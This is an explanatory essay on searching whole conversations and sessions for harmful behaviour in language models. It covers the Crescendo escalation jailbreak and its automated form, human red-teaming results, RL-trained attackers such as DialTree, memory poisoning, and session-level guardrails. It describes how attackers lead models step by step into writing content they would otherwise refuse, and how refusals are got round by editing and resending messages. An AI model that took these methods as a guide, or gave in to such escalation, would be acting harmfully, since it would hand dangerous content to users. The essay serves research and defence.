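# Searching whole conversations and sessions for harmful behaviour in language models

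## What an attacker searches over when a model keeps state

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it. To red-team a language model, testers send it messages designed to draw out replies its developer has tried to prevent, such as help with a weapon or a fraud. Developers do this before releasing a model, and outside researchers continue afterwards.

Each test has a target model (the one being tested), an attacker and a judge. The attacker supplies the messages, and may be a person, a fixed list of prompts or a second language model (an attacker model). The judge decides whether the target's replies are harmful. People judge carefully but slowly, so experimenters often use a classifier or another language model instead. The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which the judge finds a harmful reply. It depends heavily on how many tries the attacker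 gets. If each try at a goal has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, about 65%. ASR@10, which counts a goal if any of ten tries succeeds, will therefore be much higher than a single-try score on the same model.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes the usual safety filter, which scores each pair of prompt and reply in isolation and lets the conversation continue as long as no single pair breaks the rules. But a conversation can gradually become unsafe while every pair scores below the threshold, and some systems now carry information from one conversation into the next. To catch such drift, a tester has to search over whole interaction histories, meaning the ordered record of everything sent to the model and everything it returned.

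### The state and the attacker's problem

Everything that shapes the model's next reply makes up its state:

s = (conversation text, stored memory, weights)

The conversation text is what has passed between user and model since the session opened. Stored memory holds any notes that the system saves and loads again later. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training sets and that determine how the model responds to a given input. At turn t the user sends a message u(t), the model draws a reply r(t) at random from a distribution that depends on s(t) and u(t), and the state moves on:

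s(t+1) = F(s(t), u(t), r(t))

In an ordinary chatbot F does very little. It appends the message and the reply to the text and leaves the rest alone.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the same equation, but its state is only a numerical summary of the dialogue so far and has no separate component for stored notes or altered weights.

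The attacker chooses messages u(1), u(2), ..., up to some limit T, to maximise the probability that the judge finds at least one reply harmful. An adaptive attacker waits for each reply before choosing the next message. Real attackers see only the replies, but Liu and colleagues let theirs see the model's state before every message. This gives the attacker an advantage, which is sensible if the aim is a guarantee.

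"At least one harmful reply" is slightly too narrow a target, though, because several answers can each look acceptable and still add up to something dangerous. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, allow for this by letting the harmful output be a series of answers spread across a conversation. A judge can catch that kind of harm only if it reads the whole history.

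### What a session boundary clears

A session is one conversation, and its end normally triggers a reset, which returns some part of the state to its starting value. Which part depends on the system. For example, a user writes in one session that she is allergic to peanuts, then asks for a snack to take on the train. The next day she opens a new session and asks for a snack for the flight home. Whether the model can still take her allergy into account depends on what the reset cleared.

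A frozen chatbot has fixed weights and no memory. Its suggestion for the train avoids peanuts because her allergy is in the conversation text. Closing the session deletes that text, so on the second day the chatbot starts from exactly the state it was in before she first wrote to it, and may well suggest a peanut bar.

An assistant with persistent memory saves a note about the allergy during the first session. The session boundary deletes the conversation but not the note. The assistant loads the note on the second day, so the flight suggestion is safe too. Anyone with access to the memory store can read the note and delete it.

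The third system updates its weights in use. It keeps no note, but reading the first two messages shifts its weights a little. If the operator restores the original weights at the end of each session, the next session starts as it would with the frozen chatbot. If the operator keeps the new weights, the allergy may still influence the flight suggestion, but nobody can find the responsible sentence by inspecting the weights.

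| System | Conversation text | Stored memory | Weights | Can day one affect day two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen chatbot | Cleared | None | Never change | No |
| Assistant with persistent memory | Cleared | Kept | Never change | Yes, through the note |
| Weights updated in use, then restored | Cleared | None | Return to starting values | No |
| Weights updated in use and kept | Cleared | None | Keep the changes | Yes, through the weights |

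Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, distinguish episodic persistence, where state is reset often, from continual persistence, where it is kept for a long time. Frequent resets stop an error from spreading, and long retention lets the system reuse what it has learned. The survey lists failures that can occur when state is kept: weights can drift or collapse, stored notes can go stale or become contaminated, and one user's information can leak into another context. It mostly covers accidents, but an attacker can cause the same failures on purpose. In memory poisoning, for example, a text read in one session plants a note that causes harm in a later one.

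### Models that write to their own weights

The third system is unusual because language models usually keep their weights fixed while they run. A standard transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, looks back over all the preceding text for every new token (a word or piece of a word), which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. Several research groups have tried compressing the text into weights instead. In a test-time training layer, information is carried forward by a small model that is trained for one step on each new token. Titans (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), a design from Google Research, pairs ordinary attention over a short window with a long-term memory module that updates its own parameters as it reads. Inputs that differ sharply from what came before, a property the designers call surprise, produce larger updates, and a decay term makes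 room by forgetting. Titans also has a component named "persistent memory", but its parameters stay fixed during use. The original was released without code, and *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, reports that several under-specified design choices made the results hard to reproduce. Among the successors that Niu and colleagues survey, ATLAS optimises its memory over a wider stretch of context, while In-Place TTT repurposes a matrix that existing architectures such as LLaMA already contain.

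Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, used the plainest version of the idea: the model keeps training on next-token prediction while it reads. They updated only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network, alongside a second, static set of MLPs that protects what the model learned before release. In their main long-context runs, the model took one training step about every thousand tokens, so the three-message script about peanuts would never have caused a write. The model also trains on its own output once that fills a batch, so the reply in F(s, u, r) can change the weights just as the user's message can.

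All of this research uses fairly small models (3 billion parameters in the headline results of Tandon and colleagues), and test-time training layers usually keep their updates only for the current sequence. *Memoir* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) proposes a design with longer retention. It has four tiers of weights: a fast tier that can change on every pass, an episodic tier with a smaller gate on its writes, a slow tier that all users share, and a frozen tier. A "sleep" phase, proposed but not tested, would move material from the fast tier into the shared one. Such a system would have several boundaries, each clearing something different, and attacks on test-time training would have more than one possible target.

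### The size of the space

An attacker with only 100 possible messages can send 100^5 = 10^10 different sequences of messages in a five-turn conversation. Over ten sessions of five turns each, the number of possible sequences is (10^10)^10 = 10^100.

A tester running a thousand conversations a second would need about 116 days to try all ten billion histories once. Once isn't enough, because the model's replies are random, and a history that produces no harmful behaviour on one run may produce it on another. No hardware could get through 10^100 histories. Even at a billion a second, that would take 10^91 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

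The real number of possible messages is far larger than 100. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are around 10^47 messages just ten tokens long. The possible replies multiply as well. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) considers only a single prompt, and even then there are |V|^L possible outputs, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and L is the length of the reply. That is too many to compute the exact probability of harm by adding up the harmful ones, so the paper sets out to bound it from above and below.

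The size of the search space depends heavily on whether the model resets between sessions. The frozen chatbot starts session seven from the same state as session one, whatever happened in between, so ten sessions are ten separate attempts at the same space of 10^10. If the best possible single-session attack succeeds with probability p, the best ten-session attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10, at least where the harm lies within one session, and a tester learns nothing new about the model by running sessions in combination. The attacker remembers what failed, which may speed up his search but doesn't enlarge what there is to find. Once a note or a weight change carries over between sessions, they can no longer be treated separately. Session seven may be dangerous only after a particular session three, so the search has to cover sequences of sessions, and there are 10^100 of those.

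The order of messages can change their meaning, so a tester can't safely save work by counting sets of messages instead of sequences, even though this would cut the ten billion to about 92 million. Burden and colleagues give an example in which the user asks for the capital of France and then asks "What is its population?" If the user asks the second question first, "its" refers to nothing.

Order can matter for weights too, for a less obvious reason. Tandon and colleagues write their basic update as

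W(t) = W(t−1) − η ∇ℓ(W(t−1))

where ℓ is the prediction error on the latest token, ∇ℓ its gradient, and η the step size. The correction at each step depends on the weights that the previous step left behind. Imagine a model with a single weight, starting at 0, where each input pulls the weight halfway towards some value. Let the inputs be 4 and then 0: the weight goes to 2 and then back to 1. With 0 first and 4 second, it stays at 0 and then goes to 2. The same two inputs leave two different models. So a tester who has checked a set of sessions in one order has not checked them in another.

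### Four different questions

Nobody can test every history, so researchers ask narrower questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. To distinguish these questions, suppose that exactly 1,000 of the ten billion five-turn histories are harmful, meaning that each produces a harmful reply more than half the time.

Harmful histories exist, and a single example proves it. The probability threshold of one half is needed because a model that samples its words gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so without a threshold almost every such model would have a harmful history. Proving that a model has no harmful history would take exhaustive testing or a mathematical argument.

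The probability of harm depends on the distribution of conversations. If every history is equally likely, the chance of landing on a harmful one is one in ten million. A million random test conversations would miss all 1,000 harmful histories about 90% of the time, and even if all million came back clean, the usual 95% confidence limit would still allow for some 30,000 harmful histories. Real users do not pick messages uniformly. Burden and colleagues write the overall risk as a sum over kinds of user, the conversations each kind would have, the outputs that follow and the harm each output does. They explain that nobody can compute this sum because the distributions are unknown, representative data is hard to get, and the sum grows exponentially. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2025) instead defines the distribution itself, as random walks over a graph of queries covering up to 100^5 sequences.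 Its bounds hold for that distribution, and how well they apply to actual users depends on how closely the distribution matches those users' conversations.

Harm that is unlikely to occur by chance can still be easy for an attacker to find. Suppose each reply gives the attacker some hint of whether the last message brought the model closer to giving way, and he can back up and try another. He then needs at most 100 tries at each of five turns, 500 in all, to reach a harmful history that a million random tests would probably have missed. Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates in small steps, relies on something like this.

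The worst-case question is how bad the outcome can be against any attacker in a given class. In the made-up example, an attacker who may send any of the 100 messages and already knows a harmful history succeeds more than half the time. A guarantee has to cover that attacker, however unlikely he is. Only this answer carries over to the other questions, since a low worst-case bound also limits what any attacker in the class can find by searching or by chance. The value of the bound therefore depends on which attackers the class includes. The formal guarantee of Liu and colleagues covers attackers who make small changes, such as a few character edits, to reference messages. They say it does not cover attacks like Crescendo, which work on meaning.

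### Conversational complexity

In early work on how easily an attacker finds harm, Burden and colleagues studied how little a user has to say to get it. Their first measure, conversational length, is the total length of the user's messages. The two questions about France come to 53 characters, or 424 bits. The minimum conversational length of an output is the smallest total that produces it.

Length alone is a poor measure of effort, because a short string of gibberish can be harder to come up with than a long, ordinary sentence. The second measure, conversational complexity, is the Kolmogorov complexity of the user's side of the conversation, which is roughly the length of the shortest description that could reproduce it, given the history at each turn. Minimum conversational complexity is the lowest value among all conversations that lead to the output. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov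 complexity in general, so the researchers estimated it with a language model, LLaMA-2 (7B). The more predictable the user's next message is under the model, the lower the estimated complexity. They compared three conversations that all end in the same dangerous instructions. A cipher-like prompt was by far the shortest as raw text, at 128 bits against 504 for a plain two-step chat, but the LLaMA-2 estimate was lower for the chat, at 115 against 134. The LLaMA-2 ordering seems right, since anyone could type the chat.

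They then applied the measures to a red-teaming dataset from Anthropic with about 40,000 dialogues. Harmful conversations tended to be longer and more complex than harmless ones, though the two groups overlapped a lot. Length and complexity correlated at 0.949, so on this data the complexity measure added little to counting characters. A classifier using only length and complexity separated harmful from harmless conversations fairly well for a model with no safety training, scoring 0.818 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. It did much less well for a model trained on human feedback, scoring 0.622. Harmful examples were scarce for the safer model, which may explain part of the drop.

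These models are old now, and the figures are mostly of historical interest. The idea has held up better, but it has two limits. First, a minimum taken over a dataset shows only that harm is at least this easy to reach, because there may be a simpler conversation that nobody tried. Second, the measure scores the finished conversation and leaves out the search that led to it, so a two-line exchange found after ten thousand failures scores the same as one that worked the first time.

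## Crescendo and step-by-step escalation

Crescendo is an attack that a person can carry out by typing a few ordinary messages. Each message goes slightly further than the last, until the model writes something it would have refused if asked directly. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, a group at Microsoft, described it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* in April 2024, when nearly all published jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to act against its safety training) used a single prompt. They presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. Researchers still use the attack for testing, for instance in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), which applies it to models whose developers tried to remove dangerous knowledge.

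The attacker opens with a harmless, general question related to the forbidden task. Each later message asks the model to expand, combine or rewrite something it has just written. Because the model's replies supply the sensitive content, the attacker's messages can stay vague, and a filter that checks them one at a time finds nothing to block. If the model refuses, the attacker edits the refused message and resends it, or starts a new conversation when the chat interface doesn't allow editing.

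The researchers first did this by hand. They tried ten tasks, from political misinformation to drug synthesis, on seven chat systems and models of the time, with at most four attempts per task. They succeeded on 69 of the 70 pairings, though in two of those a separate filter caught the reply after the model had written it.

### Crescendomation as a search

Crescendomation, the automated version, hands the attacker's job to a language model, GPT-4 in these experiments. One run goes as follows:

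1. The attacker model reads the task, examples of successful attacks, the target's latest reply, and a log of its own earlier questions with summaries and scores of the answers. It then writes the next message.
2. The target model replies.
3. A refusal judge checks whether the target refused or a content filter stepped in. If so, the tool deletes the message from the target's conversation but keeps it in the attacker's log, and the attacker writes a different one. A run allows ten such deletions.
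4. If the target did not refuse, the reply stays in the conversation. Another judge marks it as a success or failure, gives it a score from 0 to 100, and adds the result to the log.
5. The run ends when the judge finds a success or after ten rounds. The tool makes ten independent runs per task.

Crescendomation is a greedy search with backtracking, except that it keeps the first message the target doesn't refuse instead of comparing several accepted replies at each turn and picking the best. It backs up only after a refusal, and it never returns to an earlier message that the target has already answered.

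Suppose an attacker has 100 possible openings, and only five can lead to harm. If the target answers all 100 without refusing, nothing triggers a backtrack, and a run that starts with one of the other 95 continues to its end without finding harm. If the attacker picks its opening at random, ten runs have only about a 40% chance of including a good one (1 − 0.95^10). GPT-4 presumably chooses better than that, but the tool can only find conversations that its attacker model generates. It also can't find attacks that need a refusal to stay in the conversation, because it deletes refusals, or attacks that build up over several sessions, because every run starts from nothing. Later attackers such as DialTree learn what to send through reinforcement learning, which addresses part of the problem.

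In the researchers' own tests against GPT-4, Crescendomation failed on nine of 100 tasks from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The researchers then succeeded on all nine by hand, so the search misses some attacks that work.

The judge, also GPT-4, sometimes found that a reply completed the task but still marked it as a failure because such a reply would break the rules. The researchers added a second GPT-4 pass to catch these cases and read the highest-scoring replies themselves. They also ran two commercial moderation filters as a cross-check, although those filters don't cover misinformation.

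### The 2024 results

The main comparison tested Crescendomation and four earlier methods against GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, using 50 tasks from AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. PAIR has an attacker model rewrite a prompt until it works. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the model's context with examples of harmful compliance. The Contextual Interaction Attack writes all its preparatory questions in advance, and Chain of Attack is an automated multi-turn method. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded, followed by the share of tasks on which at least one run succeeded (ASR@10 for the methods that had ten runs).

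| Method | GPT-4, per run | GPT-4, any run | Gemini Pro, per run | Gemini Pro, any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendomation | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

Russinovich and colleagues report that Crescendomation outperformed the other methods by 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro. These percentages are slightly unusual because they divide the gap by Crescendomation's own score. Against PAIR on GPT-4, for example, the gap is 56.2 − 40.0 = 16.2 points, and 16.2 / 56.2 is 29%. In percentage points, the margins are 16 to 34 on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 on Gemini Pro. When the attacker gets ten tries, the margin over the next-best method falls to 12 points on GPT-4 and 8 on Gemini Pro.

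The comparison also isn't perfectly even. Many-shot jailbreaking had no public code, so the researchers rebuilt it with examples from another dataset and cut the number of examples from 128 to 100 to fit GPT-4's limits. They ran Chain of Attack with its default settings instead of running it ten times. On the 100 HarmBench tasks, Crescendomation succeeded in 63.2% of runs, and many-shot jailbreaking, the only method it was compared with, succeeded in 38.9%.

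Two further tests show how much the conversation contributed. In the first, the researchers recorded the fewest turns needed for a successful run of each of 15 tasks on five models. Most needed fewer than five turns, and in 13 of the 75 pairings a single message was enough. Those 13 are not evidence for escalation, and *MT-JailBench* (2026) examines whether turns or retries explain the other successes.

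In the second test, they replayed successful conversations from one model on another, without adapting the messages to the new model's replies. The replayed conversations succeeded at least 90% of the time on one election-misinformation task and almost never on the hardest tasks, so adapting to the replies matters most on tasks the target model resists.

These results are all from 2024, on models that their developers have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how a current model would fare. The term "Crescendo" is also now used more loosely. The version in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* follows a five-turn script, allows at most two substitutions and ends with a multiple-choice question. That is a much smaller search than ten runs of ten rounds, so its success rates can't be compared with those in the table.

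### Human attackers

Skilled people might do better than a greedy search with a 2024 language model. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* at Scale AI, a company that runs commercial red-teaming. They had experienced red-teamers attack four defences built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, through a chat window with no access to the model's internals. Each red-teamer had 30 minutes per task. Up to three people attempted each task independently, up to two reviewers checked the successes, and GPT-4o made a final check.

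Automated, single-turn attacks had reported success rates in the single digits against these defences. On 240 HarmBench tasks, the red-teamers succeeded 70.4% of the time against CYGNET, a closed-source system whose developers had reported 0% for every attack they tried. Circuit breakers, a defence that fine-tunes the model to disrupt its own harmful outputs, had done worse than CYGNET against automated attacks but did better against the red-teamers, so automated tests would have ranked the two defences in the wrong order.

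Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks on the three open-source defences and counted a task as broken if any of the six succeeded. The human attackers still broke 47 to 157 more of the 240 tasks, a lead of 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. They also recovered biosecurity knowledge from a model that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove that knowledge. This was harder, as they spent 240 hours on 43 questions and succeeded less often than on HarmBench.

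About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. The extra turns may not have been necessary, since the red-teamers could use as many as they liked and weren't asked to try with one. They could also change the model's temperature (how random its replies are), and they had human judgement and several people per task, while all six automated attacks were single-turn. Li and colleagues therefore warn against treating the gap between human and automated results as a like-for-like comparison. The study does show that a low success rate for automated single-turn attacks did not guarantee that a model would resist a person who had half an hour to chat with it.

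### Why escalation works

Russinovich and colleagues compare Crescendo to the "foot-in-the-door" technique in psychology, where someone who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. They tested this on LLaMA-2 70B with a mild task, asking first for a history of English swearing, then for a history of a particular swear word, and finally for a paragraph containing that word. They estimated compliance from the probability of the reply's first word, since this model tends to begin refusals with "I" and acceptances with "Sure".

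The final request succeeded 99.9% of the time after both earlier steps, but 17.3% of the time without the first step. When the final message named the swear word instead of referring back to it, the success rate fell below 1%, even after both earlier steps.

The last result fits badly with the foot-in-the-door account. The model had agreed to the same two small requests in both versions, so if prior agreement explained its compliance, changing the wording of the final request shouldn't have mattered so much. It seems more likely that the vague wording avoided whatever triggers a refusal. However, this was one mild task on one model, and the first word of a reply is a crude measure.

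The researchers also fed the model its own answer to the second request one sentence at a time. Compliance with the final request rose as they added sentences, except at one in which the model remarked that the word was controversial. Compliance still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence.

A second explanation is that the conversation leads the model to represent a harmful reply as harmless. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for this in the internal activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with and without circuit breakers. They trained a small classifier, or probe, on single-turn examples to distinguish activations during harmful replies from those during harmless ones. It was more than 99% accurate on unseen examples. They then took five successful Crescendo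 conversations and fed the model each one's final reply with more and more of the preceding turns attached. The more turns they attached, the fewer words of the reply the probe classed as harmful. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the share classed as harmful rose sharply.

They also pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, so that the earlier replies no longer appeared as the model's own. The probe's readings barely changed, and the attack generally still worked. This is further evidence against the foot-in-the-door explanation, since a model that reads a transcript in a user's message hasn't agreed to anything. Hiding the model's earlier replies made the final one look more harmful in some conversations and made little difference in others, where the user's messages seem to have had most of the effect.

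Bullwinkel and colleagues call their account a possible explanation, and that caution seems right. Their evidence comes from only five conversations on two versions of one small model, and the probe may respond to some difference between single-turn and multi-turn text other than harmfulness.

Li and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that developers mostly use short exchanges to train models to refuse, and this training doesn't carry over to long ones. The circuit-breaker results support this. In its developers' tests, the defence cut the average success rate of a range of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo still succeeded 54.2% of the time, only ten points less than against the undefended model. The two figures come from different tasks and judges, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of 50 points. The explanation also fits the probe results, because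 a model trained on short harmful exchanges may never have learned to recognise long ones. Neither study tested it directly by training on escalating conversations and checking whether the gap closes.

### Scoring the whole session

The 2024 paper tested two defences that attach a reminder about ethics to every user message. They reduced the attack's success on the harder tasks but hardly affected it on others, and a larger search budget restored some of that success. In July 2025, Russinovich and Salem wrote in *Crescendo* that they knew of no defence against multi-turn attacks apart from filters on the model's output. This was already slightly out of date, because Bullwinkel and colleagues, who include Russinovich and Salem, cite two defences proposed earlier that year.

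An obvious alternative is to score the conversation as a whole. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* proposes a way to do this for the gradual slide into harm that per-turn filters miss, which it terms conversational risk accumulation. After each turn, the system computes three signals:

- Drift: how far the conversation has moved from its opening, measured as the distance between numerical representations of the two texts.
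- Accumulation: how much the model has disclosed about each person or organisation, weighted by sensitivity. The signal grows faster as a profile nears completion. For a single person whose facts are all equally sensitive, disclosing half of them gives an eighth of the maximum, and disclosing all of them gives the whole.
- Compliance: whether refusals have become rarer over the last six turns.

The simplest version rescales each signal to between 0 and 1 and adds them with weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. Signals of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6 give a score of 0.395, which is below the default warning level of 0.45. If the first two signals, drift and accumulation, both rise to 0.5, the score becomes 0.52 and the system issues a warning. An operator could also require confirmation, switch to a stricter model or end the session.

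The researchers tested this on synthetic eight-turn conversations, pairing each harmful one with a harmless one on the same topic. They measured AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a random harmful session above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every pair wrongly gives 0. The weighted sum scored 0.598. With its threshold set to catch 90% of harmful sessions, it flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. On a set of three-turn conversations containing escalating attacks and ordinary chats, it scored 0.083, because ordinary users change the subject more than attackers do. Drift is a poor signal for an attack like Crescendo, which stays close to its topic.

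A small neural network trained on the signals scored much higher, at 0.993, but fell to 0.829 when the researchers had a language model paraphrase the test conversations. A variant trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 on both the original and paraphrased conversations. The best evidence for this variant is its score of 0.929 on 750 human-written escalating attacks and 222 ordinary chats, after training only on synthetic data.

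However, the network does badly on types of attack missing from its training data. When the researchers trained the variant on four types and tested it on the fifth, it averaged 0.647. On requests split into innocent-looking fragments, it scored 0.259, much worse than guessing.

Thresholds are fragile too. On the human-written attacks, the plain network ranked sessions well, but the threshold chosen on synthetic data caught only about 21% of the attacks. The variant flagged all of 1,000 ordinary chats at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. The researchers present 0.492 as the setting to deploy and report that it caught every synthetic attack, but they chose it on the same chats they used to report the false-alarm rate. In their table, the higher threshold also catches more attacks than the lower one, which is impossible if both figures describe the same test set.

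A general-purpose safety classifier that reads the full transcript may be the better defence. Qwen3Guard, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.997 on the human-written attacks with no training on this benchmark, although Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.695. The smaller network gives a score at every turn, but it is doubtful that it also takes less compute to run. Computing the three signals took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation, while Llama Guard 3 read a whole transcript of that length in 84 milliseconds.

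## DialTree and attackers trained by reinforcement learning

The weights of Crescendomation's attacker model never change, so success on one goal doesn't help with the next. In reinforcement learning, the attacker holds many practice dialogues, a judge scores each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make messages from successful dialogues more likely. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) used this method to build DialTree, an attacker with only 8 billion parameters.

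### A dialogue as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning suits problems in which an agent makes one choice after another. The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and rewards. Guo and colleagues describe an attack this way:

- The state is the goal together with the conversation so far.
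- The action is the attacker's next message, plus a short piece of private reasoning that it writes beforehand.
- The transition adds the message and the target's randomly sampled reply to the conversation.
- The reward is 1 if the judge scores any reply in the dialogue above 0.5 for harm, and 0 otherwise.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the next state depends only on the current state and action. A frozen chatbot satisfies this, but an assistant with persistent memory doesn't, because its replies also depend on stored notes. An attacker would then face a partially observable MDP, in which it can't see part of the state. The language-model attackers below all work within one conversation with a frozen model.

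### Adaptive stress testing

Aerospace engineers had already used this formulation to look for failures in collision-avoidance systems. In adaptive stress testing, a simulator runs an encounter between two or three aircraft while a search algorithm chooses the disturbances. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied this method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that gives pilots instructions when another aircraft comes too close. They looked for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

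The simulator hid part of its state from the search, so the search chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. Repeating the same seeds reproduced the same encounter. Monte Carlo tree search was used to explore the seeds. It builds a tree of choices and uses most of its runs on branches that have scored well, but occasionally tries less explored ones. A tester who controls a language model's sampling seed and can restore its memory could handle hidden state in the same way, but an outsider with only a chat window couldn't.

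The aircraft search also had a different reward. Lee and colleagues point out that failure is nearly always possible (an oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment), so they searched for the most likely path to failure. The reward at each step is the logarithm of that step's probability, and these rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole path's probability. Suppose one near miss requires two disturbances with probability 0.1 each, while another requires one with probability 0.5 and one with probability 0.001. The paths have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0005, so the first earns the higher reward.

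DialTree's reward doesn't account for how likely a dialogue is, so a harmful dialogue that an ordinary user might type earns the same reward as one that only an attacker would produce. Its success rate therefore doesn't estimate how often users will run into harm. Search can't show that a system is safe, whether or not the reward accounts for likelihood. Lee and colleagues say that such methods generally can't prove the absence of failures. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review that notes the extension of adaptive stress testing to language models, also warns that the method gives no guarantees.

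### How DialTree trains its attacker

The attacker begins as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which often refuses to write attack messages because of its safety training. Guo and colleagues first fine-tune it on 397 example conversations, which they generated by having another model play both sides. The fine-tuning stops most of the refusals and teaches the attacker to use markers to separate its private reasoning from its message.

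The attacker then practises on 500 harmful goals against Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with frozen weights. For each goal it grows a tree of dialogues. It writes four opening messages, the target answers each, and the attacker writes four follow-ups to each answer. Five turns of this would give 4^5 = 1,024 complete dialogues, but three rules prune the tree as it grows:

- Format: discard any candidate that lacks either the reasoning or the message.
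- Topic: discard a message if a classifier gives more than a 10% probability that it contradicts the goal.
- Width: keep at most 32 conversations per turn, picking them at random from those that pass the other two rules.

A branch also stops growing once the judge finds a harmful reply. With the width rule, the attacker writes at most 4 + 16 + 64 + 128 + 128 = 340 messages per goal, instead of 1,364. The rule picks branches at random, so unlike Monte Carlo tree search, it doesn't favour promising ones. The tree supplies varied dialogues for training and isn't meant to find the best attack on any one goal.

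The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each dialogue with the others in its group, which all have the same goal. In its standard form, a dialogue's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If eight of 32 dialogues succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The algorithm makes the attacker's words in successful dialogues more likely and its words in failed ones less likely. It limits how far each update can move these probabilities, and it applies a small penalty when the attacker moves away from its fine-tuned starting point.

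This update caused an unexpected problem. Around 60% of early dialogues failed, and each failure penalised everything the attacker had written, including correctly placed format markers. As a result, nearly all its dialogues were malformed within 40 training steps, and the reward collapsed. Guo and colleagues fixed this by skipping the format markers when they apply a penalty, while still reinforcing them in successful dialogues. The malformed share then stayed below 50% for most of the training. Skipping the markers in successful dialogues as well only delayed the collapse.

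### Credit for a success

DialTree gives one reward per dialogue, so every message in a successful dialogue gets the same credit, even a clumsy opening that later messages had to make up for. The difficulty of telling which messages earned the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

The tree helps because many of its dialogues share an opening. Suppose the attacker tries two openings, A and B, and continues each in four ways. Three of the dialogues with opening A succeed, and none with opening B do. The average reward is 0.375, each success has an advantage of 1.29, and each failure has one of −0.77. Leaving aside an adjustment for length, the advantages sum to 3 × 1.29 − 0.77 = 3.1 for opening A and 4 × −0.77 = −3.1 for opening B. With eight unrelated dialogues, each opening would appear once, and the algorithm couldn't tell a good opening from a lucky continuation.

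The reward is also sparse: most dialogues earn nothing. If all 32 dialogues for a goal fail, they all have an advantage of zero, so the attacker learns nothing from that goal. A weak practice target may help because attacks on it succeed more often. Guo and colleagues suspect that sparse reward also explains why performance improved as dialogues lengthened from one turn to five, then declined slightly at seven.

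The tree adds less to DialTree's success than reinforcement learning on separate dialogues does. On ten of the test targets, the attacker's average success rate was 43.9% after fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning on separate dialogues raised this to 68.8%, and a tree with two branches per turn raised it to 77.3%. The 8.5-point gain from the tree is uncertain because results varied between training runs. Over five runs of DialTree with different random seeds, the standard deviation was 6 points on GPT-4o and almost 11 on Grok-4. The format and topic rules had a larger effect than the tree, as removing both lowered the success rate by an average of 25 points on the three targets tested.

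### Results on larger models

Guo and colleagues tested the trained attacker on 200 HarmBench goals that weren't in its training. It had one dialogue of up to five turns per goal, without tree search. A reply counted as harmful only if GPT-4o gave it the top score on a five-point scale. Among earlier methods, X-Teaming, a system of cooperating language models from Rahman, Jiang and colleagues' *X-Teaming* (2025), did best on average, and ActorAttack, which approaches the harmful topic through related people and things, did best on Claude Sonnet 4.

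| Attacker | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-oss-20B | Average over 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialTree | 86% | 71% | 53.5% | 81.5% |
| DialTree's attacker, fine-tuned only | 44.5% | 1.5% | 3% | 37.0% |
| X-Teaming | 48% | 9.5% | 29% | 37.3% |
| ActorAttack | 25.5% | 26% | 32% | 22.1% |

DialTree's average was 44.2 percentage points higher than X-Teaming's. Before any reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned attacker did about as well as X-Teaming on average but failed almost completely on the most resistant models. Reinforcement learning made the largest difference on those models.

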